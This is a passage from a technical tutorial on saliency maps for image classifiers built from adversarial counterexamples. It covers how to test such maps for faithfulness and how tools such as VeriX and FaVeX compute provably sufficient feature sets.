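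Dividing the pixels by rank always produces the full range of colours, even if the network is hardly sensitive to any pixel. The picture of the ship therefore shows where the sensitivity is concentrated but not how strong it is. The searches within each feature show its strength. Changing a single pixel was enough to produce a counterexample in features 1 to 3 of the ship and features 1 to 5 of the 70 km/h sign.

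A safe-radius map of the sign would depend on the metric. In L0, five of the ten features would tie for the highest possible sensitivity, because each has a counterexample that changes only one pixel. In L1, the map could separate them by the size of the change. Feature 1 needed a change of just over 0.79, about four-fifths of an input value's range, so its one-pixel change was not subtle.

In both pictures, the features with single-pixel counterexamples rank highest. This is only weak evidence that the two methods confirm each other, because the pixels that lower the confidence most are naturally the most likely to change the label on their own. Measuring safe radii for superpixels or SIFT features would be a better check, because those features don't depend on the network.

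### Counting across many counterexamples

A single counterexample shows only one way to change the label, but counting how often each feature is changed can combine many counterexamples. The program runs a large number of playouts or random attacks, cleans up each counterexample, and adds 1 to the score of every feature that still contains a change. A high score means the feature often takes part in the label changes that this particular search finds. The total computation is that of the searches plus the clean-ups.

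Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan count successful attacks over the whole image. Their random attack picks one pixel, sets its values to a fixed magnitude while keeping their signs, and checks the network's label. It makes half as many trials as there are pixels and returns the fraction that succeeded. Recording the position of each success would produce a saliency map with almost no extra computation.

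Such a map would not always be informative. At the highest strength, almost 80 per cent of the tested pixels in CIFAR-10 pictures could change the label, so most of the map would be bright. That strength is also far outside the range of values in a valid picture.

For ImageNet, the attack changed 50 pixels at a time and made up to 5,000 trials per picture. A 224 by 224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so each pixel was changed in at most about five trials on average. That is too few for a reliable score per pixel, although the same number of trials could be enough for a map of larger patches.

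Adding up the playout counts for each feature in the game programs' search trees would also give a map, but it would mainly show where the search had been. During playouts, the program by Wicker and colleagues selects SIFT keypoints in proportion to their response strength, so a keypoint three times as strong as another would get about three times as many visits even if the network ignored that part of the picture. Dividing each feature's successes by its attempts would remove some of this bias.

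One advantage of counts is that they can reveal features that matter only in combination. Suppose a program sets the toy classifier's inputs to 0 in random order until the label becomes B. Two-thirds of the resulting counterexamples contain a, half contain b, and half contain c. Cleaning up removes b or c whenever a is also present, so two-thirds of the counterexamples then contain only a, and the remaining third contain b and c together.

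Another option is to count only the input whose change finally flips the label. The scores are then 2/3 for a and 1/6 each for b and c. In this special case, the map from the counterexample search matches the Shapley values of a team game in which the reward is 1 if the label changes and 0 if it doesn't.

### Six maps of one decision

The table compares the maps for the toy classifier at the input (1,1,1), along with each input's contribution to the score.

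| Map | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in the nearest L2 counterexample | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Changed in the nearest L0 counterexample | Yes | No | No |
| Safe radius when only this input may change | 0.875 | None | None |
| Largest drop in the score | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Share of random counterexamples, after clean-up | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Contribution compared with (0,0,0) | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The L2 metric squares each change, so several small changes give a smaller distance than one large one. Lowering a alone would give a distance of 0.875, compared with 0.65 when all three inputs change. L0 counts the inputs that change, regardless of how much, so changing only a gives the smallest distance.

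Inputs b and c have no safe radius because neither can change the label alone, but they can change it together, so they appear in the random counterexamples. The largest drops and the contributions do not depend on whether the label changes, so both measures give b and c substantial scores.

The largest drops equal the contributions, and the L2 changes are in the same proportions, because each input affects the toy classifier's score at a constant rate, whatever the values of the others. The most damaging value of each input also happens to be 0, the baseline for the contributions. A baseline of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) would halve the contributions but leave the largest drops unchanged. In a real network, the three maps can rank the pixels differently.

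The distance-based maps also depend on how close the original point is to the decision boundary. If the constant in the formula is 6.5 instead of 5.5, the original score falls from 3.5 to 2.5. The contributions and the largest drops stay the same, but the L2 changes shrink to 0.34, 0.26 and 0.17. Changing b alone can now change the label, with a safe radius of 0.83, and the radius for a falls to 0.625. Two L0 counterexamples are now equally near, one that changes only a and one that changes only b, so the L0 map marks a or b depending on which counterexample the search finds.

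## Checking whether the map shows what the network relies on

A properly made counterexample map shows which values the search changed to get a different label from the network. Viewers usually also assume that the network relied on the marked places for its original answer. That assumption can be wrong for several reasons, most of which a fairly simple test can detect.

### Several nearest counterexamples

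If two counterexamples are equally near, a map of the nearest one is arbitrary. A near tie is almost as bad, because a trivial change to the input can alter which one the search finds. *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations* (Mishra, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) describes this for loan decisions, where a "counterfactual" is a small change that would have got the applicant approved. Gradient searches can end in different local minima for two applicants whose incomes barely differ, and a developer can deliberately train a network to cause this.

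If a map changes between runs or between nearly identical inputs, that is a sign that it may not show what the network relies on. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measured how much a map changes when the input is altered slightly. They took the top-ranked fifth of the pixels in an MNIST digit, altered the digit by a distance of at most 0.1, and recorded the largest share of those pixels that dropped out of the top fifth. (Their printed formula uses the largest overlap between the two sets where it should use the smallest.) Their own attack-based maps lost 61 per cent of the pixels, gradient maps lost 45 per cent, and a random ranking lost 85 per cent. A method that averages gradients over many reference images lost 20 per cent.

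They suspect that their maps are unstable because the network's decision boundary is unstable. Even if they are right, that doesn't help someone who has only one map. It is better to run the search many times and show how often each feature appears.

### Metric, step and target class

The toy classifier showed that changing the distance metric can turn a single bright spot on the map into a uniform grey. Changing the size of the manipulation step can do the same, even with the same metric. The table gives the nearest L2 counterexample to (1,1,1) for s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5 on grids of different spacing.

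| Step | Change in a | Change in b | Change in c | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| No grid | 0.48 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

With a step of 1, only a matters, and with a step of 0.5, all three inputs matter equally. With a step of 0.25, b and c could also switch order of importance. Halving the step and comparing the maps is a quick way to check whether the map depends on the step size.

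The map also depends on the target class. Hsieh and colleagues made a separate map of a handwritten 7 for each wrong answer. The map for 9 marks the upper left, where extra ink would close the loop, and the map for 2 marks the lower right, where a horizontal stroke would go. An untargeted search finds whichever wrong class is nearest, so a map is hard to interpret unless its caption names that class.

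### Features cut from another map

A saliency map built on DeepGame's sensitivity groups partly repeats the ranking used to define those groups, so a map that traces a ship's outline is not independent evidence that the network relies on the ship.

Superpixels, SIFT features and plain grids all avoid this. *Don't Lie to Me! Robust and Efficient Explainability with Verified Perturbation Analysis* (Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid for the method described below. If a pattern disappears when a grid is used instead, it probably came from the original grouping, although grid cells much larger than the sensitive spots can also blur a real pattern.

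### Evidence that the original decision never used

An attack can change a label by weakening the evidence for the original class or by adding evidence for another. Suppose a network with two classes gives raw scores of 5 and 3, which it converts into confidences of 0.88 and 0.12. An alteration raises the second score to 5.1 and leaves the first at 5. The label flips, and confidence in the original class falls to 0.48 even though its score has not changed. A map based on confidence, such as the one by Ruan and colleagues, would show a bright spot where the input was altered.

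Recording the raw scores for both classes before and after each change shows whether the change removed evidence for the original class, added evidence for the new one, or did both. *Interpreting Adversarial Examples by Activation Promotion and Suppression* (2019) reports that attacks commonly do both, and links the effect to the image regions that distinguish the classes. Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025) give vivid examples of added evidence in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*. They used a modified gradient to push ordinary photographs towards the class "ostrich", and necks, eyes and beaks appeared in pictures that had contained no ostrich.

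Whether this is a fault depends on the question the map is meant to answer. Hsieh and colleagues count the blank pixels to the left of a handwritten 1 as relevant because they keep it from being a 4 or a 7. Marking those pixels helps explain why the digit isn't a 4, but does little to show which strokes made it a 1.

### Patterns that people cannot see

Counterexample maps often look like noise, but Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, give a reason to hesitate before calling such a map bad. In their paper, a "feature" is a pattern that a network can turn into a number, such as how furry a picture looks, not a group of pixels. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if the average of y × f(x) over the data is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed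 change to each picture. A "non-robust feature" is useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture that equals the label in 95 pictures out of 100 and has the opposite sign in the rest averages 0.9. If an attacker can always reverse its sign with an invisible change, the average under attack is −1.

Ordinary training rewards accuracy, so a network has no reason to prefer ears and tails to faint textures. To test whether such patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that looks wrong to people:

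1. They took each training picture and chose another class for it.
2. They altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class.
3. They relabelled it with the new class, so a picture that still looked like a dog might now be labelled "cat".
4. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones with correct labels.

With randomly chosen classes, the new network correctly classified 63.3 per cent of CIFAR-10 test pictures, compared with 10 per cent for guessing and 95.3 per cent for normal training. In a harder version, every picture of a given class was assigned to the same wrong class, so a network that learned from the visible content would misclassify the test pictures. Accuracy was still 43.7 per cent. The alterations must therefore have contained information that helps to classify real photographs.

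If a network uses patterns like these, a noisy map may be accurate, and smoothing it until it looks sensible hides part of what the network does. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that explanations of such a network cannot be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. I think this is slightly too strong, because some of the patterns may lie in places that people recognise. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of visible objects, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that the patterns are as useful as natural ones, arguing that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

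### Quirks of a single network

The experiment shows that only some counterexamples use real patterns in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) separate these from the rest by training four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting weights. If an alteration to the input also changes the copies' answers, it probably changed a pattern that all of them learned. If the copies' answers hardly change, it exploited a weakness specific to the attacked network's weights.

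Each counterexample's score is the shift in the copies' average output divided by the typical difference between genuine pictures of the two classes. The table shows how many successful counterexamples scored below 0.1 on an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Largest change allowed per value | Counterexamples that barely moved the copies |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
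| 8/255 | 0.2% |

This is a problem for the search game, which looks for the nearest counterexample and so may favour the kind most likely to be a quirk. The figures come from L∞ attacks, and the share could differ for counterexamples that change a few pixels a lot. A map of a quirk is still correct for the network under test, and matters to anyone deploying it, but it isn't evidence of what the network learned about ships or traffic signs.

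Retraining the network is the best check, although it assumes that the retrained copies learn much the same patterns, which may not be true for every architecture. Another check, which takes less computation, is to apply the random flips, crops, rotations and colour shifts used in training to the counterexamples. After these changes, ordinary counterexamples kept their wrong label 95 per cent of the time, while 86 per cent of those designed not to fool the copies went back to the original label.

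### Why robustly trained networks give cleaner maps

Adversarial training trains a network on counterexamples so that it learns to resist them. Gradient maps of these networks tend to look more like the object in the picture. Ilyas and colleagues derive a similar effect in a simple model with two bell-shaped classes, where robust training can align the gradient more closely with the line joining the two class averages.

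However, the cleaner map comes from the adversarially trained network, so it can't be used to explain the ordinary one. In the experiments by Crawford and colleagues, adversarial training raised the average L∞ change needed to manipulate data patterns from 0.013 to 0.051, but accuracy on unaltered pictures fell from 94.1 to 87.8 per cent. Someone choosing which network to deploy may well decide that the gains are worth the lost accuracy.

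### Changing the top-ranked features together

Scores that treat features one at a time miss combinations, such as b and c in the toy classifier. Hsieh and colleagues test a ranking by changing whole sets of features at once. They measure two distances:

- **Top features free.** Only the top-ranked features may change. If the ranking is good, a counterexample should be near, so lower is better. They call this Robustness-Sᵣ.
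- **Top features fixed.** Everything else may change. If the ranking is good, a counterexample should be far away, so higher is better. They write this with a bar over the S.

They repeat both measurements with the top 5 per cent of features, then 10 per cent, and so on up to 45 per cent, and calculate the area under each curve. In the toy classifier, the ranking a, b, c gives free distances of 0.875 for one input and 0.70 for two, and the area under the line between those points is 0.79. The ranking a, c, b gives 0.875 and 0.78, with an area of 0.83. The first ranking is better because its area is smaller.

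Their mapping method, Greedy-AS (short for "greedy by set aggregation score"), treats the fixed test as a game in which an explainer picks features to protect and an attacker looks for the smallest change to the rest. This is close to DeepGame's competitive version, while the free test corresponds to the cooperative one. A simple greedy program would add the single feature that helps most at each step, and would overlook b and c. Greedy-AS instead draws 5,000 random subsets of the remaining features, measures the distance for each, and uses linear regression to estimate each feature's average contribution. It adds the top 5 per cent and repeats the process.

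The regression approximates the Banzhaf value, which is similar to the Shapley value but gives every subset equal weight. If the reward is 1 whenever the free inputs can change the toy classifier's label, then input a gets 3/4, and inputs b and c get 1/4 each instead of 0.

The table shows the areas for 100 pictures from each dataset, with distances in L2. SHAP is a common way to approximate Shapley values.

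| Ranking | MNIST, free (lower is better) | MNIST, fixed (higher is better) | ImageNet, free | ImageNet, fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |
| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Simple greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
| Plain gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |

Interactions matter, since the simple greedy ranking is barely better than chance in the free test on MNIST and slightly worse than chance on ImageNet. But the plain gradient does well. In the free test on ImageNet, it did not differ significantly from Greedy-AS, and it took 0.024 seconds per picture, compared with 136 seconds for Greedy-AS.

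All the distances come from a gradient attack, so they are upper bounds. This is a particular problem for the fixed test, because when the attack gets stuck, the measured distance is large and the protected features look more important than they are.

### EVA: verified bounds in place of attacks

Fel and colleagues designed EVA (Explaining using Verified perturbation Analysis) to remove both the uncertainty of attacks and the computation they require. They report that earlier methods needed over 50,000 attacks per explanation in some cases. The settings of Greedy-AS lead to a number of that size, since it ranks half the features in ten rounds of 5,000 subsets each.

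EVA starts from the "adversarial overlap", the largest amount by which any rival's score can exceed the current class's score when the input changes by at most ε. A verifier can't usually compute this exactly, so EVA uses a proven upper limit: the rival's highest possible score minus the current class's lowest possible score. The importance of a group of pixels u is then

EVA(u) = overlap with everything free − overlap with u held fixed

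In the toy classifier, the overlap is the lowest possible score with its sign reversed. With ε = 0.5 in L∞, the score can fall to 3.5 − 4.5 = −1, so the overlap is 1. If a is held fixed, the score can't fall below 1, so the overlap drops to −1 and a scores 2, the size of the drop. The same calculation gives 1.5 for b and 1 for c. A negative overlap also proves that no counterexample exists within range.

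On MNIST, EVA made 500 maps in 1.29 seconds, compared with 335 seconds for Greedy-AS, and on CIFAR-10 it took 12.7 seconds, compared with 4,618. Verifying a full ImageNet network took too much computation, so Fel and colleagues estimated the range of an inner layer by random sampling and verified only the layers after it, which means the result is no longer guaranteed. That version took about a minute per map, compared with half an hour for Greedy-AS.

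The verifier guarantees an upper limit on each overlap separately. EVA reports the difference between two of these limits, which is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower limit on the true difference. If the true overlaps are 1.0 and 0.5 but the verifier's limits are 1.5 and 1.4, EVA reports 0.1 instead of 0.5. Tighter limits gave better maps in the MNIST tests. But a version of EVA that used random sampling instead of a verifier scored slightly better than the verified one on the free test for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. Verification made EVA more than ten times as fast as this version, and the quality of the maps seems to depend more on the formula than on verification.

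EVA also misses features that can substitute for each other. Suppose either of two pixels can change the label on its own, and their effects are equally strong. Fixing one pixel still leaves the other free to change the label, so the overlap stays the same and both pixels score 0. Fel and colleagues prove that EVA ranks the pixels of the nearest counterexample first, but the proof assumes that the nearest counterexample is unique and that the bounds are exact.

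### Does a robustness test favour robustness maps?

Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed Greedy-AS to do well on their test. Fel and colleagues point out a further bias, which is that the test scores the Greedy-AS map with the same attack used to make it. If that attack misses something, both the map and the test will miss it too.

Their results fit this. Greedy-AS had the best free-test score of the nine methods they tried on MNIST, 0.061 against 0.069 for EVA, but the worst score on a deletion test, which removes the top-ranked pixels and measures how the prediction falls. It scored 0.260 on that test, against 0.089 (lower is better). Hsieh and colleagues, however, had ranked Greedy-AS first on MNIST deletion. Both groups replaced deleted pixels with random values, but they used different programs, and one network was convolutional while the other had only dense layers. A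 ranking of methods doesn't carry over from one set-up to another.

The test is still valid if a map is supposed to show where small changes alter the label. But it should use a different attack or a verifier, and include the plain gradient in the comparison.

### What replaces a deleted pixel?

Deletion tests have their own bias. A network's input must have a value for every pixel, so the program has to replace the deleted pixels with a filler, such as black, grey, noise or a blur, called the baseline. An insertion test instead starts with a picture made entirely of baseline and adds the top-ranked pixels.

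Deleting a pixel that already equals the baseline changes nothing, so the test gives it no importance. With a baseline of 1, this is true of every value in the toy input (1, 1, 1). When deletion does have an effect, the pixels' ranking can still depend on the baseline. At the input (0.5, 1, 1), setting one value to 0 lowers the score by 2 points for a, 3 for b and 2 for c, so b should rank first. Darkening one value by 0.25 instead lowers the score by 1 point for a, 0.75 for b and 0.5 for c, so a should rank first.

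*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best method changes with the baseline even for linear models. It also compares more than 15 methods on over 2,000 ImageNet pictures and finds that their deletion ranking depends heavily on the baseline. On MNIST, Hsieh and colleagues found that SHAP had the best deletion score of all the methods when deleted pixels were set to black, but did worse than a random ranking when they were set to white.

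Insertion rankings are steadier, but Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the insertion score comes from pictures unlike anything the network trained on, so the stability may mean little. Every baseline they tested either left information in the picture or produced strange pictures. They propose using an artificial image that leaves the network's penultimate layer close to zero, which improves on this trade-off. Robustness tests need no baseline because they use small changes, but they do need a metric and an attack.

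### Randomising the network

Mishra and colleagues describe a simpler check, introduced by Adebayo and colleagues, which replaces the network's trained weights with random ones and makes the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original was showing something about the picture or the saliency method rather than anything the network had learned. Some saliency methods always fail this check.

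Hsieh and colleagues randomised only the last layer and compared the maps from before and after. The rank correlation was 0.11 for SHAP, 0.18 for Greedy-AS, 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for a method that blanks out one feature at a time. Lower is better, since a map that reflects what the network relies on should change when the weights do. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because maps of pure noise would also be uncorrelated.

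The check should be especially useful for counts taken from the game's search tree, because the SIFT keypoints that guide the search don't depend on the network's weights.

### Faithfulness tests disagree with each other

A map is "faithful" if it accurately reflects how the network behaves on that input. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that standard tests of faithfulness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these tests are sufficiency, which keeps only the selected features and checks that the score holds up, and comprehensiveness, which removes them and checks that the score falls.

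These tests can conflict without either being wrong, as a small example shows. Let the score be 0.5 × max(p, q) + 0.4 × r. Suppose all three inputs are 1, and removing an input sets it to 0. The full score is 0.9. Keeping only p gives 0.5 and keeping only r gives 0.4, so p is the better explanation by sufficiency. Removing p leaves the score unchanged, because q is still 1, while removing r lowers it by 0.4, so r is the better explanation by comprehensiveness.

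Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of test should be justified by the claim being made and by how people will use the explanation. This is fairly easy to apply to counterexample maps. If the claim is "changes here can alter the label", the right test lets the top features change. Testing the claim "these pixels hold the decision in place" means keeping those features fixed, and a firm answer requires the proofs covered in the next section.

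Other recent work also gives little reason to rely on a single metric. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly, and recommends using several and reporting where they disagree. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) warns that the usual tests can unfairly penalise a method whose scores lead to a different amount of information being removed, and corrects for this. Satkiewicz and colleagues compared their modified gradients with ordinary ones on five metrics and three networks, and the modified version was better in 46 of 60 comparisons. This is a good result, but a badly chosen subset of the comparisons would have made the method look either better in every case or like a failure.

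Saliency maps are hard to check because nobody knows the right map for a real network. *XAI-Units* (2025) addresses this with unit tests for attribution methods. The toy classifier can serve the same purpose, because a method that gives the wrong map for three input values is unlikely to do better with 150,528.

### A checklist for a published map

1. Does the caption give the distance metric, the step, the rival class and the search method?
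2. Do other random seeds and slightly altered inputs produce much the same map?
3. If the features came from a sensitivity ranking, does the pattern survive on a plain grid?
4. Is a counterexample nearer when the top features are free, and further away when they are fixed, than with the same number of random features?
5. Did the changes lower the original class's raw score, or only raise a rival's?
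6. Do the counterexamples also fool a retrained copy of the network?
7. Does the map fall apart when the weights are randomised?
8. Does it beat a plain gradient map on a test it was not designed for, with more than one baseline if the test deletes pixels?

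## Finding feature sets that provably fix the decision

A set of features provably fixes the decision if we can prove that the label cannot change while those features keep their values and all the others vary. A ranking of pixels does not guarantee that the top ones form such a set. The result depends on how much variation is allowed, so the definitions start with ε, the most that any one input value may change.

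A set of features is sufficient if holding them at their original values keeps the label the same, however the other features change within the allowed range. A set is contrastive if changing only its features within that range can alter the label. Adding features to either kind of set preserves its property. The whole image, for example, is trivially sufficient. The informative sets are the minimal ones, which lose the property if any feature is removed.

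### Both kinds of set in the toy classifier

The toy classifier has the score s = 4a + 3b + 2c − 5.5 and gives label A to the input (1,1,1). With ε = 1, each free input can fall to 0.

| Held fixed | Free to change | Lowest score | Can the label change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| b and c | a | −0.5 | Yes |
| a and c | b | 0.5 | No |
| a and b | c | 1.5 | No |
| a | b and c | −1.5 | Yes |
| b | a and c | −2.5 | Yes |
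| c | a and b | −3.5 | Yes |

The minimal contrastive sets are {a} and {b, c}. The minimal sufficient sets are {a, b} and {a, c}, because holding either pair keeps the score above 0, while holding a single input does not. The set {a, b} is also contrastive, since it contains a. It can be both because holding the two inputs fixes the label, and changing them can alter it.

A smaller range gives different sets.

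| ε | Minimal contrastive sets | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | None | The empty set |
| 0.4 | {a, b, c} | {a}, {b} and {c} |
| 0.75 | {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} | {a, b}, {a, c} and {b, c} |
| 1 | {a} and {b, c} | {a, b} and {a, c} |

At 0.3 the label is safe with nothing held fixed, so there is nothing to explain. At 0.4 an attacker has to change all three inputs to change the label, so holding any one of them fixed keeps it safe. This is true even of input c, which has the smallest weight. Being in a sufficient set is therefore weak evidence that a feature matters more than others.

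### The duality between the two kinds of set

Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set, as in each row of the second table. If a sufficient set shared no features with some contrastive set, all the features in the contrastive set would be free to change, and some allowed change to them would alter the label, so the first set would not be sufficient. Conversely, if a set is not sufficient, some allowed change to the features outside it alters the label, so those outside features form a contrastive set that shares no features with it.

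So a set is sufficient exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive set, which makes it a hitting set of the contrastive sets. In *On Relating Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) proved that a general form of this duality relates explanations to adversarial examples. They extended earlier results from fault diagnosis and knowledge compilation, and gave algorithms for computing explanations from adversarial examples and vice versa.

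Because of the duality, counterexamples can help find sufficient sets. The features that a counterexample changes form a contrastive set, provided the change is within the range, and every sufficient set must include at least one of them. If an attack finds ten counterexamples, no two of which change the same feature, every sufficient set has at least ten features. If changing a single feature can change the label, every sufficient set must include that feature. DeepGame found single-pixel counterexamples in five of the ten features of its 70 km/h sign, so if the range allows those changes, any sufficient set built from the ten features must include those five.

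### Freeing one feature at a time

The standard procedure starts with every feature held fixed and tries to free them one by one:

1. Take the next feature on the list.
2. Ask a verifier whether the label can change when this feature and all those already freed vary within ε.
3. If the verifier proves that it cannot, free the feature permanently.
4. If the verifier returns a counterexample, keep the feature fixed and move on.

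Suppose the program tests the toy inputs in the order c, b, a with ε = 1. Freeing c leaves the score at 1.5 or more, so c stays free. Freeing b as well could lower the score to −1.5, so b stays fixed. Freeing a together with c could lower it to −2.5, so a stays fixed too. The result is {a, b}. If b comes first, the result is {a, c}.

One pass is enough to make the set minimal, because a counterexample that makes the program keep a feature remains possible however many other features the program frees later. Cleaning up a single counterexample may take several passes, because it tests only one set of altered values, whereas the verifier covers every allowed value. A 784-pixel digit takes 784 verifier runs. Each kept pixel comes with a counterexample that shows one way the label could change if that pixel were free.

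### Minimal does not mean smallest

The order in which the program tests the features can affect the size of the minimal set it finds, as well as the set's contents. Suppose a label changes only if input p changes together with at least one of q, r and t. If the program tests p first, it frees p and then has to keep q, r and t. If it tests p last, it frees the other three and keeps only p.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is much harder. One method uses the duality. It collects contrastive sets, computes the smallest set that hits them all, and uses the verifier to check whether that set is sufficient. If it isn't, the counterexample supplies another contrastive set and the method repeats. In the toy classifier, if the first contrastive set is {a}, the smallest hitting set is also {a}, and the verifier refutes it by changing b and c. The smallest set that hits both {a} and {b, c} has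 two inputs, for example {a, b}, which the verifier confirms is sufficient. No smaller set is sufficient, because it would miss at least one of the two contrastive sets. For an image, the number of contrastive sets can grow exponentially, so most programs instead compute a minimal set, testing the inputs in a good order.

### What a time-out does to the guarantee

If the verifier runs out of time on a feature, the program has neither a proof nor a counterexample, so the safe response is to keep the feature fixed. The final set is still sufficient, because the program frees a feature only when it has a proof. But the set may be larger than necessary.

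Freeing a feature because no attack succeeded would instead make the set smaller but remove the guarantee. A small set from a method without proofs is therefore not necessarily better than a large one from a verifier.

### VeriX

*VeriX* (Wu, Wu and Barrett, 2022) applied the procedure to image classifiers. Min Wu, the first author, had also led the work on DeepGame. The paper's definition follows the "optimal robust explanations" that La Malfa, Kwiatkowska and colleagues introduced for text classifiers in 2021. That work assigns each feature a penalty and looks for the sufficient set with the lowest total penalty, mostly allowing only substitutions from a finite list of similar words. VeriX treats all pixels equally and lets their values vary continuously. It uses "optimal" to mean only that a set is minimal.

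VeriX tests the least sensitive pixels first. To rank them, it sets each pixel to 0, or reverses it from dark to light, and measures the drop in the network's confidence. On MNIST digits with a range of 5 per cent, this order gave sets of 181 pixels on average, compared with 294 for a random order. On traffic signs with a range of 0.5 per cent, the order mattered less, with 357 pixels against 384. The networks were tiny, but finding a set still took about three minutes for a digit and 14 for a traffic sign. The digit classifier had two hidden layers of ten neurons each and was 92 per cent accurate.

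Inconclusive checks, such as time-outs, can enlarge the sets. When a faster verifier that often returns "unknown" replaced the complete one, the digit sets grew from 181 to 331 pixels, while the time fell from 175 to 106 seconds. For the traffic signs, which had a much smaller range, the sets grew by only 8 per cent and the time hardly changed.

Wu and colleagues also compared VeriX with Anchors, which picks patches of an image that are supposed to be almost enough to fix the label and checks them by sampling. When they pasted the chosen patches onto 1,000 other images, only 37 of 100 digit explanations kept their label every time. The same table lists VeriX at 100 per cent, but that figure is for changes of up to 5 per cent, and the VeriX guarantee does not cover pasting its sets onto new backgrounds.

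The sets often include blank background, which will puzzle anyone who expects them to trace a digit's strokes. For a handwritten 2, VeriX kept some dark pixels on the left and in the middle, where white ink could have turned the digit into a 0 or a 3. The definition requires this because a pixel that could help create another digit has to stay fixed.

The range is hard to choose in practice. For one handwritten 0, a range of 1 per cent left every pixel free, while larger ranges left progressively fewer free. Wu and colleagues suggest colouring each pixel by the range at which it becomes free, which combines the sets into a graded saliency map. This works only if the sets are nested, which is not guaranteed. If the program tests the toy inputs in the order a, b, c, it keeps {b, c} fixed at ε = 0.75 and {a, c} fixed at ε = 1, so b is fixed at the smaller range but free at the larger one.

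### Better orders and larger batches

*Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents VeriX+, a second version of the program that improves both the order in which it tests pixels and the search. To choose the order, VeriX+ lets each pixel vary alone over the actual range, ε, and computes a proven lower bound on the score of the current class. It tries to free the pixels with the highest bounds first. It also tests pixels in batches. If the verifier proves that half the list is safe to free, the program frees that half at once; otherwise, it splits the half again. For a given order, this produces the same set as testing one pixel at a time.

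For a convolutional network that classifies traffic signs, with a range of 1 per cent, the average set shrank from 569 to 356 pixels, and the time to find it fell from 32 minutes to about four. For digits, the sets were barely smaller, but finding them for a convolutional network took 42 seconds instead of 439.

A larger set can be a sign that the prediction is wrong. On a digit network, the sets averaged 177 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for wrong ones. A decision close to the boundary can be changed in more ways, so its set has to include more pixels to rule them out. A simple classifier that used set size and confidence together identified wrong predictions with 82 per cent accuracy on digits and 73 per cent on traffic signs. But size alone was about as good as confidence alone, and confidence takes only a single run of the network. Set size did better than confidence at detecting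 inputs of the wrong kind, such as photographs given to a digit classifier.

### Proving things about a smaller network

Verification takes most of the time, so another approach is to verify a smaller network. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) replace neurons that behave alike over the range with an interval that covers anything they could have contributed. The reduced network outputs a range of scores for each class instead of a single score. If the lowest score for the current class is above the highest score for every other class, the original network's decision can't change either, and the feature is safe to free.

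If the proof fails on the reduced network, the program runs the suspected counterexample through the original. If the counterexample is real, the feature must stay in the set. Otherwise, the reduction was too coarse, so the program restores some neurons and tries again. It starts with 10 per cent of the neurons and adds 10 percentage points each time. If it tests the features in the same order as the standard procedure and has enough time, it ends with the same set.

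This reduced the average time by 41 per cent on MNIST, 36 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 56 per cent on traffic signs, though the traffic signs still took 10,235 seconds each, or nearly three hours. The benefit is clearer under a time limit, since after 10,000 seconds the standard procedure had reduced the traffic-sign sets to 502 pixels and the new one had reduced them to 231.

Bassan and colleagues also checked the sets that Anchors produced and found that only 25 per cent were sufficient on MNIST and 3 per cent on CIFAR-10. This test is fairer than pasting in new backgrounds because it allowed only small changes. If the inputs run from 0 to 1, the range of 0.001 used on CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of one grey level, which is less than an image file can record.

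### Invariants, counterfactuals and unknowns

On a large network, time-outs can largely determine the result. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2026), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, ran the standard procedure on networks with about 230,000 ReLU neurons and a limit of 60 seconds per query. A CIFAR-10 picture took seven hours and left 731 pixels fixed on average. The verifier found no counterexample for any of these pixels, so the procedure kept them all because of time-outs.

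Their program, FaVeX, therefore puts features into three groups. Invariants are features that it has proved safe to let vary, counterfactuals are features for which it has found a counterexample, and unknowns are features on which the verifier timed out. FaVeX lets the unknowns vary in all later queries, which widens the search for counterexamples. Holding both the counterfactuals and the unknowns fixed is provably enough to fix the decision, but holding only the counterfactuals fixed may not be.

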